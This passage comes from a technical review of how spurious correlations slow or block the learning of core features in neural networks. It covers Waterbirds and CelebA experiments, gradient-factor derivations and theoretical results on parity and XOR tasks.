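On clothing, the p = 1 network did about as well as one that had only learned to tell a 0 from a 1. Presumably filters that distinguish a round shape from a narrow one also help a lot in distinguishing a coat from a dress. The high decoded accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network learned anything about clothes in the 500 epochs it saw them. By this report's definitions, the core feature is absent on both MNIST-Fashion and MNIST-CIFAR, and the two differ only in how accurately the core label can be decoded from unrelated features.

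On MNIST-MNIST, by contrast, errors fall from 7.5% with transferred features to about 1%, so the network does seem to have learned to distinguish 7s from 9s, even though it gives them no weight in its predictions. The control network never saw a bottom half during training, however, so exposure to 7s and 9s alone could have improved the features. A better control would show the bottom halves during training but pair them with labels at random. In the comparable runs by Hermann and Lampinen, described earlier, training made features unrelated to the label harder to decode. If Dominoes networks behave similarly, exposure alone would lower the decoded accuracy, so the 99% reflects learning.

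At p = 0.95 and p = 0.99, decoded accuracy exceeded transfer accuracy on all three datasets. The control therefore supports the claim that the networks learned the core feature when the training data included counterexamples. At p = 1, where there were no counterexamples, the control undermines the claim that they learned it on two of the three datasets.

The same doubt applies to the decoded accuracy of 77.3% on ColorMNIST at p = 1, which has no comparable control. A lot can be decoded even from random features. Hermann and Lampinen used the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet to identify which of 23 letters an image showed, and were right more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

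### Waterbirds without its minority groups

Results on photographs look much more favourable to the core feature. Besides the pretrained Waterbirds networks at p = 0.5 and p = 0.95 described earlier, Kirichenko and colleagues trained one at p = 1 and one on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey (%) |
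| --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.5 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| p = 0.95 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| p = 1 | 38.4 | 94 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

On images of birds against a grey background, the network trained without counterexamples did as well as one trained without the spurious correlation. The grey background is the same for every bird, so the network can only score well on both classes by using the birds. The reversed task, with the background as the core feature, gave the same pattern at p = 1. Worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

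The Waterbirds network behaved differently from what Shah and colleagues described. At p = 1, the Dominoes networks gave the core feature no detectable weight, but the Waterbirds network still got 38.4% of its worst group right and classified birds on grey backgrounds without further refitting. It used both the bird and the background, but relied more on the background. Consistent with this, Kirichenko and colleagues found that, for a network trained on Waterbirds, the output score of each image was close to the sum of the scores for its bird alone and its background alone. If the scores also add up this way at p = 1, the bird determines the answer when the background is neutral, and a strong background outweighs the bird when the two disagree.

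The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it had no correlation to exploit. It still scored 75.2% on ordinary images, about the same as the network trained at p = 0.95. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower accuracy as much as a learned shortcut does, so a poor worst-group score does not by itself prove that a network learned the correlation.

### Which counterexamples were really missing

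Kirichenko and colleagues also removed minority groups from four standard benchmarks, trained networks on what was left, and refitted the last layer on a group-balanced sample of the original training data. The networks therefore learned their features without minority examples, and only the last layer was fitted to them. The benchmarks were Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the spurious feature is negation words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. For both text datasets, they started from BERT, a pretrained language model.

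| Dataset | Worst group, all training data (%) | Worst group, minority groups removed (%) | The same after refitting (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 21.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 8.4 | 66.5 |

(The Waterbirds figures differ a little from those above because the training settings differ.)

They concluded from these results that ordinary training produces good enough features even when a network sees no minority examples. But removing the "minority groups" brings p to 1 on only some of these datasets.

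On CelebA they removed only the blond men. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) lists 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 non-blond women and 66,874 non-blond men in the training set. If gender is used to predict hair colour, with women predicted to be blond and men not, then the non-blond women are counterexamples too, and they make up 44% of the images that remain. Gender agrees with hair colour in about 56% of the remaining images, compared with 55% before the removal.

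Removing the blond men lowered worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 21.7% because the network could then classify every man as not blond without using hair colour. However, only 24% of the women in the reduced data are blond, and the network has to learn hair colour to tell them from the others. The 89.0% after refitting therefore shows that a network can learn hair colour from women and that the resulting features also work for men, but it is not evidence about p = 1.

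MultiNLI has a similar problem. Its smallest groups are the 3,513 sentence pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Without them, a negation word would always signal a contradiction. But 57,498 of the 68,656 contradictions (84%) have no negation word, and the network would still have to distinguish these from more than 130,000 other pairs without one. Most of the training set would still require the core feature, so it is not surprising that worst-group accuracy hardly changed.

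Waterbirds and CivilComments are the two real cases of p = 1. For CivilComments, the researchers kept only toxic comments that mention one of the groups and non-toxic comments that mention none. According to their group counts, this removes about 103,000 of 269,000 comments, and a network can classify all the rest by whether they mention a group. Worst-group accuracy fell to 8.4%, and refitting the last layer raised it to 66.5%. Training the features on all the data and refitting the last layer on held-out comments gave 70.1%. The difference of 3.6 points is small for such a drastic change to the training set.

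On CelebA, refitting the last layer on training images gave 80.7% when the network had seen every group and 89.0% when it had not seen the blond men. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this difference to the refitting rather than to better features. A network represents the minority images it trained on differently from new images of the same kind, so a last layer fitted to those training images transfers poorly. When they refitted on held-out images instead, the network that had seen every group reached 88.3%, almost the same as the network that had not.

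### What the networks already knew

All the networks in these benchmark runs were pretrained on other data. To see how much pretraining contributed, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network without training its features further, and separately trained networks from random weights on the full datasets.

| Features | Waterbirds, decoded accuracy (%) | CelebA, decoded accuracy (%) |
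| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 2.6 |
| Random start, then trained on the dataset | 53.9 ± 1.8 | 85.0 ± 2.1 |
| ImageNet, then trained on the dataset | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |

On Waterbirds, decoded accuracy was 89.9% after training at p = 1 and 88.7% using ImageNet features with no training on Waterbirds. The true gain may be somewhat more than 1.2 points, because the p = 1 network's last layer was fit on smaller balanced samples. These had 224 images each, since they came from the training set, where the smallest group has 56 images. The samples for the ImageNet features came from the validation set and had 532. Either way, the ImageNet features already contained nearly all the information about birds.

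The evidence still supports a narrower but useful claim than the original one, which is that fine-tuning on perfectly correlated data did not erase a feature the network already had. This was not guaranteed, since Hermann and Lampinen found that training on perfectly correlated features could push the harder one below its level in an untrained network. For a pretrained network, p = 1 holds only during fine-tuning. ImageNet has many classes of bird that background alone cannot tell apart, so pretraining had already favored learning what birds look like.

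Other evidence points to pretraining. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* plots the representations of Waterbirds images in two dimensions and finds much more structure related to the type of bird in a pretrained network than in one without pretraining. When pretrained networks selected Waterbirds images to be labelled, they also picked those with mismatched backgrounds disproportionately often. A network that encoded only backgrounds could not single out these images.

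Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison with many more networks. A ResNet-50 went from 88.2% with ImageNet features alone to 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. ConvNeXt Large, a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species, went from 94% to 94.3%. They therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of what a network learns about core features, especially after large-scale pretraining. Training on the other three image datasets in this comparison improved the features of every network they tried. On CelebA, however, the best network without any training on that dataset's faces reached 88.3%, compared with 92.2% for the best network with such training.

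Starting from random weights would remove the influence of pretraining, but on Waterbirds the network then learns almost nothing about the birds. Even at p = 0.95, with all 240 counterexamples in the training set, decoded accuracy was only 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, since fewer than 4,800 images are too few to learn good features from scratch. Removing the counterexamples therefore cannot show how much they help the network learn the core feature, because accuracy has almost no room to fall.

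For CivilComments, the paper gives no result for BERT's features before fine-tuning. The 66.5% could reflect something BERT learned about toxicity from the perfectly correlated comments, or something it had already learned from books and Wikipedia.

CelebA could provide the missing test on photographs. Networks trained on it from random weights reach a decoded accuracy of 85.0%, so accuracy has plenty of room to fall. Removing the blond men and the women who are not blond would leave 89,754 images in which every woman is blond and no man is. Researchers could train a network from scratch on these images and compare it with one trained to recognise gender when hair colour is unrelated to it, to see whether training at p = 1 teaches a network anything about hair.

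## Why does a stronger correlation slow the learning of the core feature?

On the Dominoes images, about 80 counterexamples were enough for a network to learn to represent cars and trucks. So few can be enough because examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently contribute almost nothing to each training step. Each step changes the weights along the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which the average loss falls fastest. An example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the network's remaining error on it.

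Learning an easy spurious feature removes most of this error early in training. Once a Waterbirds network relies on the background, it has little error left on the majority images to reduce by learning about the bird. Its errors on the counterexamples are large, and it can correct them only by using the bird, but there are few such images. A stronger correlation leaves less error on each majority image and fewer counterexamples, so the network learns the core feature more slowly.

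*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for a closely related effect. In its simplified setting, one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears only in some. The frequent feature reduces the gradient available for learning the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of this effect for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In the introductory example of their paper, *Gradient Starvation*, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate was enough to separate the classes, the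 network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

The shifted points have p = 1 because one easy feature classifies every example. Later work gave a formula for how much of the gradient remains when p is below 1.

### How much of the gradient remains

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derived this formula in *Complexity Matters* for data with two classes. The label y and the spurious feature s are each +1 or −1, and s equals y in a fraction p of the examples. The network outputs a number h, and its loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−yh)). The probability it assigns to class +1 is σ(h), where σ is the same squashing function as before.

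1. **Find the best predictor that uses only s.** Its output has the form h = γs, and its average loss is p·log(1 + e^(−γ)) + (1 − p)·log(1 + e^γ). The derivative with respect to γ is σ(γ) − p, which is zero when γ = log(p/(1 − p)). The best output is therefore log(p/(1 − p)) times the spurious feature. It gives probability p to the class that the spurious feature indicates.

2. **Find the error that this predictor leaves.** The derivative of the loss with respect to h has the size of the probability assigned to the wrong class. This is 1 − p on a majority example and p on a counterexample.

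3. **Compute the gradient on the core weights.** Suppose that another part of the network, whose output is still close to zero, could learn the core feature. Let w be one of its weights, and let D be the average of y·∂h/∂w over balanced data, where s is unrelated to y. Let D₁ and D₂ be the same average over majority examples and over counterexamples. Balanced data contain both kinds equally, so D₁ + D₂ = 2D. The size of the gradient on w is then

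   p·(1 − p)·D₁ + (1 − p)·p·D₂ = 2p(1 − p)·D.

4. **Compare it with the gradient without the correlation.** At p = 0.5 the expression equals D/2. Dividing by this gives the factor 4p(1 − p).

If we ignore the imbalance between the two classes in Waterbirds, a network that has fitted the background leaves an error of 0.05 on each of the 4,555 majority images and 0.95 on each of the 240 counterexamples. The errors sum to about 228 in each group, or 456 in total. Without the correlation, all 4,795 images would start with an error of 0.5, for a total of about 2,400. The gradient towards the core feature is therefore 19% of what it would be without the correlation.

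| p | Best output, log(p/(1 − p)) | Gradient factor, 4p(1 − p) | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.04 | 25 times |
| 0.995 | 5.3 | 0.02 | 50 times |
| 1 | unbounded | 0 | unbounded |

In this calculation, the counterexamples supply exactly half of the gradient that drives learning of the core feature, although they are often said to supply all of it. At p = 0.95, each counterexample contributes 19 times as much as a majority example, but there are 19 times as many majority examples. The counterexamples are still essential because they keep the network from becoming more confident in the spurious feature. The two groups push the weight on s in opposite directions, and at the best predictor their effects cancel. Without counterexamples, that weight would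 keep growing and the error on the majority would shrink towards zero.

Step 3 also shows that the correlation changes the size of the gradient on the core weights but not its direction. A network that trains for long enough on fresh examples should therefore still learn the core feature at any p below 1.

The factor falls smoothly as p rises and reaches zero only at p = 1. When the minority share q is small, the factor is close to 4q, so each halving of q doubles the time needed for the same progress.

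At p = 1, the push towards the core feature reaches zero only when the spurious output is infinite, which never happens in an actual network. In a simple model, the spurious output grows like the logarithm of training time t, so the error on each example falls like 1/t. The total push towards the core feature then grows only like log t, so training ten times as long adds a fixed amount. For p below 1, the total push grows in proportion to t until the network has partly learned the core feature.

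The derivation assumes that the spurious part of the network has already reached its best output and that the rest outputs almost nothing. It also assumes that the core and spurious features are computed from separate inputs, and it averages over unlimited data. The factor therefore describes the initial speed of core learning. It does not give the total training time, which the same paper measured separately against p, and it cannot show what happens when a network memorises a small set of counterexamples.

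### When the spurious feature comes first

The spurious part can reach its best output before the core feature develops only if the network learns the spurious feature faster. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for this. They assigned the core and spurious features strengths β_c and β_s, which determine how fast the network would learn each feature if it always agreed with the label. At the start of training, the core part of the output grows at a rate of β_c/2 and the spurious part at β_s(2p − 1)/2. The spurious feature is ahead if

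β_s(2p − 1) > β_c, or equivalently p > ½(1 + β_c/β_s).

A spurious feature twice as strong as the core feature is learned first when p is above 0.75, and one ten times as strong when p is above 0.55. A spurious feature no stronger than the core feature is never learned first. These thresholds apply to the order of learning and don't imply that the core feature is lost when p is above them.

Fazla and Hashemi also proved that, when this condition holds, the network at first gets worse at classifying the counterexamples. The expected loss on counterexamples rises above log 2, the loss of an undecided network, while the expected loss on majority examples falls below it. In an extension where feature strengths vary between examples, some counterexamples avoid this early rise in loss because their core feature is strong or their spurious feature is weak.

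The core part's initial speed, β_c/2, does not depend on p. Qiu and colleagues' calculation for their own task gives the same result. At initialisation, the gradient on the core inputs exceeds the gradient on irrelevant inputs by the same amount at every p, while the excess on the spurious inputs is proportional to 2p − 1. The slowdown in learning the core feature therefore develops after the first step, as the network learns the spurious feature.

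Fazla and Hashemi's second theorem describes the beginning of this slowdown. After a short time t, the core part grows at a rate of roughly

β_c/2 − (t/8)·[β_c² + β_c·β_s·(2p − 1)²].

The first term in the brackets comes from the core feature's own progress, which reduces the error that drives further core learning. The second comes from the spurious feature. Here 2p − 1 is the correlation coefficient r, and it is squared because a stronger correlation makes the spurious part grow faster and also makes that growth remove more of the error that would drive core learning. The earlier factor also contains r², since 4p(1 − p) = 1 − r². Once the network has fully fitted the spurious feature, the gradient towards the core feature has fallen by a fraction r², or 81% at p = 0.95.

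These theorems apply to an idealised, infinitely wide network in the neural tangent kernel regime, where training adjusts the output without changing how the network relates one example to another. They also assume that the core and spurious parts share no weights, and the second theorem uses a linear approximation. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its outputs for photographs of landbirds on land, for the birds cut out of them, and for the backgrounds alone. The outputs for the backgrounds settled much sooner than those for the birds, as the theory predicts for a strong spurious feature. They did not measure β_c or β_s on these photographs, so the result supports the predicted order of learning but does not test the threshold.

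A toy experiment tested the threshold using a linear model with two inputs, β_c·y and β_s·s. The behaviour on counterexamples reportedly changes where β_s(2p − 1) exceeds β_c. But in this model each strength affects the output twice, once through the gradient and once through the input, so the loss on counterexamples should begin to rise where β_s²(2p − 1) exceeds β_c². For a spurious input twice as large as the core input, this moves the boundary from p = 0.75 to p = 0.625. The experiment confirms that there is a transition but is weak evidence for the exact boundary reported.

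### Separate neurons for the two features

The derivation treats the network as two parts, one for each feature. Qiu and colleagues looked for such parts in networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained on a continuous supply of new examples. In one task, both features were parities, which depend on whether the number of −1s in a set of inputs is odd or even. The spurious parity used four inputs and the core parity used ten. In another task, both features were "staircase" functions, in which learning the simple terms helps a network learn the more complex ones.

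At p = 0.9, the neurons split into two groups. Some developed large weights on the spurious inputs early on and kept them. Others, which had not developed these weights early, gradually developed large weights on the core inputs. A four-layer network showed the same split, with core neurons in one layer receiving input mainly from core neurons in the layer below.

The spurious neurons rarely switched to the core feature. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a result about neurons whose spurious weights are so large that the spurious inputs alone determine whether the neuron is active. The gradient on such a neuron's core weights averages out to zero, because a single input to a parity carries no information about the label. These neurons still take up part of the network, and a small network might have too few others left to learn the core feature at all.

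The evidence for separate groups is weaker in image networks. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious feature, then counted the neurons with substantial weights in each. Waterbirds had 135 core neurons and 72 spurious neurons, with 6 in both groups. CelebA had 149 core neurons and 134 spurious neurons, with 12 in both. Setting the weights of the shared neurons to zero only slightly reduced the score for decoding the core feature, from 0.834 to 0.779 on Waterbirds and from 0.814 to 0.792 on CelebA, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

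The overlap is small, but so is the overlap expected by chance. Two random groups of these sizes, drawn from the 2,048 inputs to a ResNet-50's last layer, would share about 5 neurons for Waterbirds and 10 for CelebA. The counts show that the two features can be read mostly from different neurons, but not that training actively separates them.

### Why the spurious neurons persist

A network that has learned the core feature no longer needs the spurious one, but in the parity task, training removed it only when the correlation was weak. When p was about 0.6, the total weight on the spurious neurons fell as the network learned the core feature, and the spurious feature became harder to decode. At high p, the weight stayed high and the spurious feature stayed easy to decode through extended training, even with a penalty on large weights.

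Qiu and colleagues analysed this with a network whose output is γ_s·s + γ_c·y, where γ_s and γ_c measure its confidence in each feature. Its average loss is

p·log(1 + e^(−γ_c − γ_s)) + (1 − p)·log(1 + e^(−γ_c + γ_s)).

For any finite γ_c and any p above 0.5, the best γ_s is positive. A network that is not yet certain about the core feature still gains by using the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues state that γ_s goes to zero as γ_c grows without limit, but minimising their formula gives a different answer. For large γ_c, the loss is close to e^(−γ_c)·[p·e^(−γ_s) + (1 − p)·e^(γ_s)], which is smallest at

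γ_s = ½·log(p/(1 − p)).

The best weight on the spurious feature therefore falls to half its original value and stays there, however well the network has learned the core feature. At p = 0.95 it falls from 2.9 to 1.5, and at p = 0.6 from 0.4 to 0.2. This strengthens their explanation of why spurious neurons persist at high p. The formula explains the fading at p = 0.6 less well, because it predicts a small weight but not that the feature disappears from the representation.

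The same formula shows that the slowdown is greatest when the network starts to learn the core feature, and eases during training. The gradient towards the core feature starts at 4p(1 − p) times its value on uncorrelated data with the same γ_c, and this ratio rises towards the square root of 4p(1 − p). At p = 0.95 the ratio goes from 0.19 to 0.44, and at p = 0.99 from 0.04 to 0.20.

Refitting the last layer works by lowering the weight on the spurious neurons. On balanced data, the best γ_s is zero for every γ_c. In the experiments, refitting on such data brought their average weight close to zero.

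| Last layer | Parity: core | Parity: spurious | Staircase: core | Staircase: spurious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before refitting | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Refitted on the skewed data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Core weights also fell, but by much less. The ratio of core to spurious weight on the parity task rose from 1.6 to 57. Even refitting on the original skewed data raised it to 3.6, so some of the reliance on the spurious neurons was left over from earlier in training. Refitting improved worst-group accuracy most early in training, when the core feature was present but the last layer still relied mostly on the spurious neurons.

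### Large learning rates can break up the spurious neurons

The persistence of spurious neurons also depends on the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at a range of learning rates on datasets including the parity task at p = 0.9 and coloured digits at p = 0.975. Accuracy on test data without the correlation rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. On the coloured digits, the accuracy gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 percentage points for a simple fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50.

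Barsbey and colleagues' explanation begins with the same early phase, in which the network fits the majority using the spurious feature. Large steps make the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in wrong answers on the counterexamples. Multiplying all outputs by k increases the loss on a misclassified counterexample roughly in proportion to k, but shrinks the loss on a majority example exponentially. The counterexamples then dominate the loss, as if the training set contained more of them. Barsbey and colleagues propose that the resulting large updates repeatedly reset the neurons that carry the spurious feature.

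In the two-part model at p = 0.95, with the spurious output at its best value, counterexamples account for 75% of the loss and half of the gradient towards the core feature. If that output doubles, they account for 99% of the loss and 95% of this gradient. But the gradient towards the core feature also shrinks, from 0.19 to about 0.1 of its value without the correlation, because the majority now contributes almost nothing. Overconfidence therefore does not speed up core learning directly. The benefit has to come from the reset. The gradients on the spurious weight from the majority and the counterexamples no longer cancel, so a large step can cut that weight sharply. The majority examples then have errors again, which can drive learning of the core feature.

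The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Across datasets, the networks with the highest accuracy on uncorrelated test data were those in which counterexamples had at some point made up the largest share of the loss in a batch. This correlation fits the explanation but does not establish that the resets caused the improvement, and Barsbey and colleagues describe their account as far from complete. They also did not measure decoded accuracy, so the gains could reflect a better core representation, less weight on the spurious feature, or both.

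Spurious neurons that persist at high p when the learning rate is small may not persist when it is large, provided that the training data contain some counterexamples to trigger large updates. Qiu and colleagues trained their parity and staircase networks at a learning rate of 0.0001, while Barsbey and colleagues followed image networks through training at rates of 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.1, the early focus on the spurious feature faded as the counterexamples came to dominate the loss.

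## At what correlation strength does learning of the core feature stall?

With unlimited fresh training data, a stronger spurious correlation delays learning of the core feature, but no correlation strength below 1 seems to stop it permanently. Experiments still show apparent thresholds because training always ends at some point, and a network that needed twice as much training can score as badly as one that would never have learned the core feature.

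### Training time as the correlation rises

Qiu and colleagues measured this delay on strings of +1s and −1s. The core and spurious features are Boolean functions that each turn a different set of positions in the string into a single +1 or −1, and the remaining positions are noise. With probability p, the researchers drew a random string on which the two functions agree, and otherwise one on which the functions disagree. The core function always gives the correct label, so only the spurious feature and limited training time can keep a network from a perfect score.

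They trained the previous section's 100-neuron network on batches of 64 new strings. An "epoch" here means 10,000 strings, or about 156 steps, rather than a pass through a fixed dataset. Because every batch is new, the network cannot reduce its loss by memorising counterexamples.

Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs the network needed to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core function on test strings where the two features are unrelated. Because the outputs are +1 and −1, this correlation is twice the accuracy minus one, so 0.95 means 97.5% accuracy.

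Training time hardly changed until the correlation strength p reached about 0.8, then climbed steeply. Even at p = 0.99, when each epoch has only about 100 counterexamples, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly.

This shape can arise without any abrupt change at 0.8. If training time grows as 1/(4p(1 − p)), the inverse of the gradient factor derived in the previous section, then raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 0.6 times the training time at p = 0.5. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 adds more than 22 times that baseline. On a plot tall enough to include the value at 0.99, this smooth curve looks flat between 0.5 and 0.8.

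The target also becomes harder to reach as p rises. To classify counterexamples correctly, the core part of the output has to outweigh the spurious part. In the two-part model of the previous section, with the spurious output always at its best value, this happens once the core output reaches

½·log((3p − 1)/(1 − p)).

That is 1.0 at p = 0.8, 1.8 at p = 0.95 and 2.6 at p = 0.99. A refitted last layer could use the core feature before this point, so the measured times probably overstate the delay in learning the representation.

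The learning curve for parities has a sudden transition, and Qiu and colleagues found that convergence after it was much slower when p was above 0.9. They also found that repeated parity runs differed greatly when p was high and the spurious parity was fairly complex, so a single run is a poor guide to where the slowdown begins. Results were much more consistent for the staircase functions, which a network learns term by term.

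When the data were limited, networks trained at high p failed to learn the core parity instead of learning it slowly. Qiu and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with a fixed set of 40,000 strings, and these networks ended up much less accurate. At p = 0.99, the set contains 400 counterexamples. A network that trains on them repeatedly can fit them one by one, which removes the errors that would otherwise have driven it to learn the core parity.

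### Two proposed causes of the steep rise

Qiu and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why the threshold exists. One is that the spurious feature gives a stronger gradient than the core feature only when p is high enough. The other is that spurious neurons are harder for the network to unlearn at high p.

They calculated the gradients at the start of training for parities. Suppose that all of a neuron's initial weights are equal, so that it is active when most of its inputs are +1. Let ξ_k be the correlation between this majority vote and the product of k of the inputs. For a spurious parity of s inputs and a core parity of c inputs, the gradient on the relevant inputs exceeds the gradient on irrelevant ones by

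- (p − ½)·F(s) for each spurious input, and
- ½·F(c) for each core input,

where F(k) is the size of ξ_{k−1} − ξ_{k+1}. A parity of more inputs has a smaller F, and for strings of a fixed total length the decline is roughly exponential in the number of inputs. The spurious gradient is the larger of the two if

p > ½·(1 + F(c)/F(s)).

This has the same form as Fazla and Hashemi's condition for a network to learn the spurious feature first, with F in place of their feature strengths.

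For the parities in most of these experiments, the formula gives a threshold well below 0.8. The spurious parity had four inputs and the core parity had ten, in strings of 20 positions. The majority vote needs an odd number of positions, so we can calculate the values for 19 and 21 instead. F(10)/F(4) is then about 0.08 or 0.05, and the spurious gradient overtakes the core gradient at p = 0.54 or 0.52. A crossing at 0.8 would require a spurious parity almost as complex as the core one. (The calculation also assumes initial weights of +1 and −1, whereas the networks in the experiments started from the usual small random weights.) The initial gradients can therefore explain why the network learns the spurious parity first, but not why training time begins to rise at 0.8.

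The other hypothesis fits the direction of the effect. At high p, as the previous section described, spurious neurons keep their weights after the network has learned the core feature, and they occupy part of its capacity. But the ideal spurious output, log(p/(1 − p)), also rises smoothly through 0.8, so this hypothesis doesn't explain an abrupt change either. Qiu and colleagues did not test it separately, for example by resetting the spurious neurons partway through training and checking whether the delay disappeared. The simplest reading of their sweep is that learning slows smoothly as p rises, with the delay becoming noticeable at about 0.8, and that neurons stuck on the spurious feature perhaps make it worse at high p.

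### A network that must learn XOR

The gradient factor describes a network that has already learned the spurious feature but hasn't started learning the core one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) mathematically analyzed a network's training from its random starting weights, without assuming that the network had separate parts for the two features.

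Each input x in their model has d values, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither value carries any information about the label on its own. The third value, x₃, is the spurious feature. It agrees with the label in a share p = 1 − q of the examples, and the remaining d − 3 values are noise. (They write λ for q, while Qiu and colleagues write λ for p, so a larger λ means a weaker correlation in one paper and a stronger one in the other.)

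The network has one hidden layer. A neuron with input weights w and output weight a contributes a·max(0, w·x), and the network's output is the average of these contributions. At the start, w has length θ and a random direction, and a is either θ or −θ. Training adjusts both layers at a learning rate η, using a fresh batch of examples at every step.

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, had already analysed the same task without a spurious correlation. She proved that a network of this kind learns XOR from about d examples, times a power of log d, in at most about log(d)/η steps. Methods that leave the network's features almost unchanged need on the order of d² examples. The number of steps is small because the component of a neuron's weights along the direction that matters for XOR grows exponentially. This component starts at about θ/√d, because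 the direction is one among d, and exponential growth can make up the factor of √d in a time proportional to log d.

That direction is x₁ − x₂ for a neuron with a positive output weight and x₁ + x₂ for one with a negative output weight. We call the size of the weights along this direction the core weight, and the weight on x₃ the spurious weight.

### How the spurious bit gets ahead

A neuron can help predict the label from x₃ only if its output weight a and its spurious weight have the same sign. In about half of the neurons, the signs initially differ. Each training step changes the spurious weight by roughly η·a·(½ − q), which always moves it towards the sign of a. The spurious weight starts at only about θ/√d, while a starts at θ, so the signs align after only about √(log(d)/d)/η steps.

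Once the signs agree, the two weights reinforce each other. The spurious weight grows exponentially, increasing at each step by an amount proportional to η(|w₃| + θ). After about another log log(d)/η steps, it is much larger than the rest of the neuron's weights, and the sign of the network's output matches x₃ on nearly every input.

The core weight also grows exponentially during this time, but it gets a smaller initial push. XOR produces a gradient only through inputs for which x₁ and x₂ determine whether the neuron is active. When the core weight is small, the noise nearly always determines this instead, so the constant part of the gradient is smaller for the core weight than for the spurious weight by a factor of about √d. The core weight therefore lags behind the spurious weight at this stage, although the spurious feature is not yet slowing its growth.

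The suppression comes in the last phase, which takes up most of the training. Let γ be the average size of the spurious output. An ordinary majority example then has an output of about γ in favour of the correct class, and a counterexample has about γ in favour of the wrong one. The spurious weight changes at each step by roughly

η·w₃·(1 − q − σ(γ)).

This is positive as long as the network's confidence in the spurious feature, σ(γ), is below the share of examples in which that feature matches the label. As γ grows, the error on each majority example shrinks like e^(−γ), and the gradient on the core weight shrinks with it. The counterexamples still have large errors, but they are too rare in this setting to compensate. Over the whole phase, the core weight grows by at most a power of log d, far short of the factor of √d it needs.

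### What the theorem establishes

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if q is far below 1/log d, then at the end of this training the network gets nearly every majority example right but follows x₃ on nearly every counterexample and so gets it wrong. Both bounds have the form d^(−C), so accuracy on counterexamples goes to zero as d grows.

The amount of training is close to what suffices for XOR alone, with small differences that depend on the initial weights. If θ shrinks only like a power of 1/log d, the batches are about as large as Glasgow's and there are fewer steps by a factor of log log d. If θ shrinks like a power of 1/d, the number of steps matches hers but the batches are much larger, so the network is trained on more data than it would need for XOR in her setting and still fails to learn it. However, as LaBonte and Muthukumar point out, smaller initial weights also slow the learning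 of XOR, so part of that failure may be due to the initial weights rather than the correlation.

The condition on q comes from the last phase of the proof. The proof needs the spurious weight to keep growing until the end of training, which requires q to stay below e^(−γ). By then, γ has grown to about log log d, so e^(−γ) is about 1/log d. The earlier phases also work for a constant q.

For d = 100, 1/log d is about 0.22, and for d = 1,000,000 it is about 0.07. The theorem does not establish these as the shares of counterexamples at which networks of those sizes start to fail, because "far below" describes behavior as d grows without limit and has no stated constant. The theorem guarantees failure when its condition holds, but does not determine what happens otherwise.

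The result concerns the network's predictions, but the proof also describes its representation. The spurious weight becomes so dominant that, on nearly every input, x₃ determines whether a neuron is active. Refitting the last layer should then not recover the core feature, by the same argument as for Shah and colleagues' theorem. LaBonte and Muthukumar did not analyse refitting.

### When the share of counterexamples stays constant

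For a constant q, LaBonte and Muthukumar provide simulations and a simplified calculation, but no theorem about the full network. In the main simulations, d was 100, the learning rate was 0.05, the network had 10 neurons, and each batch had 5,000 examples. When q was large enough, several neurons began to learn the XOR direction around step 500, after about 2.5 million examples. The core weights then overtook the spurious ones.

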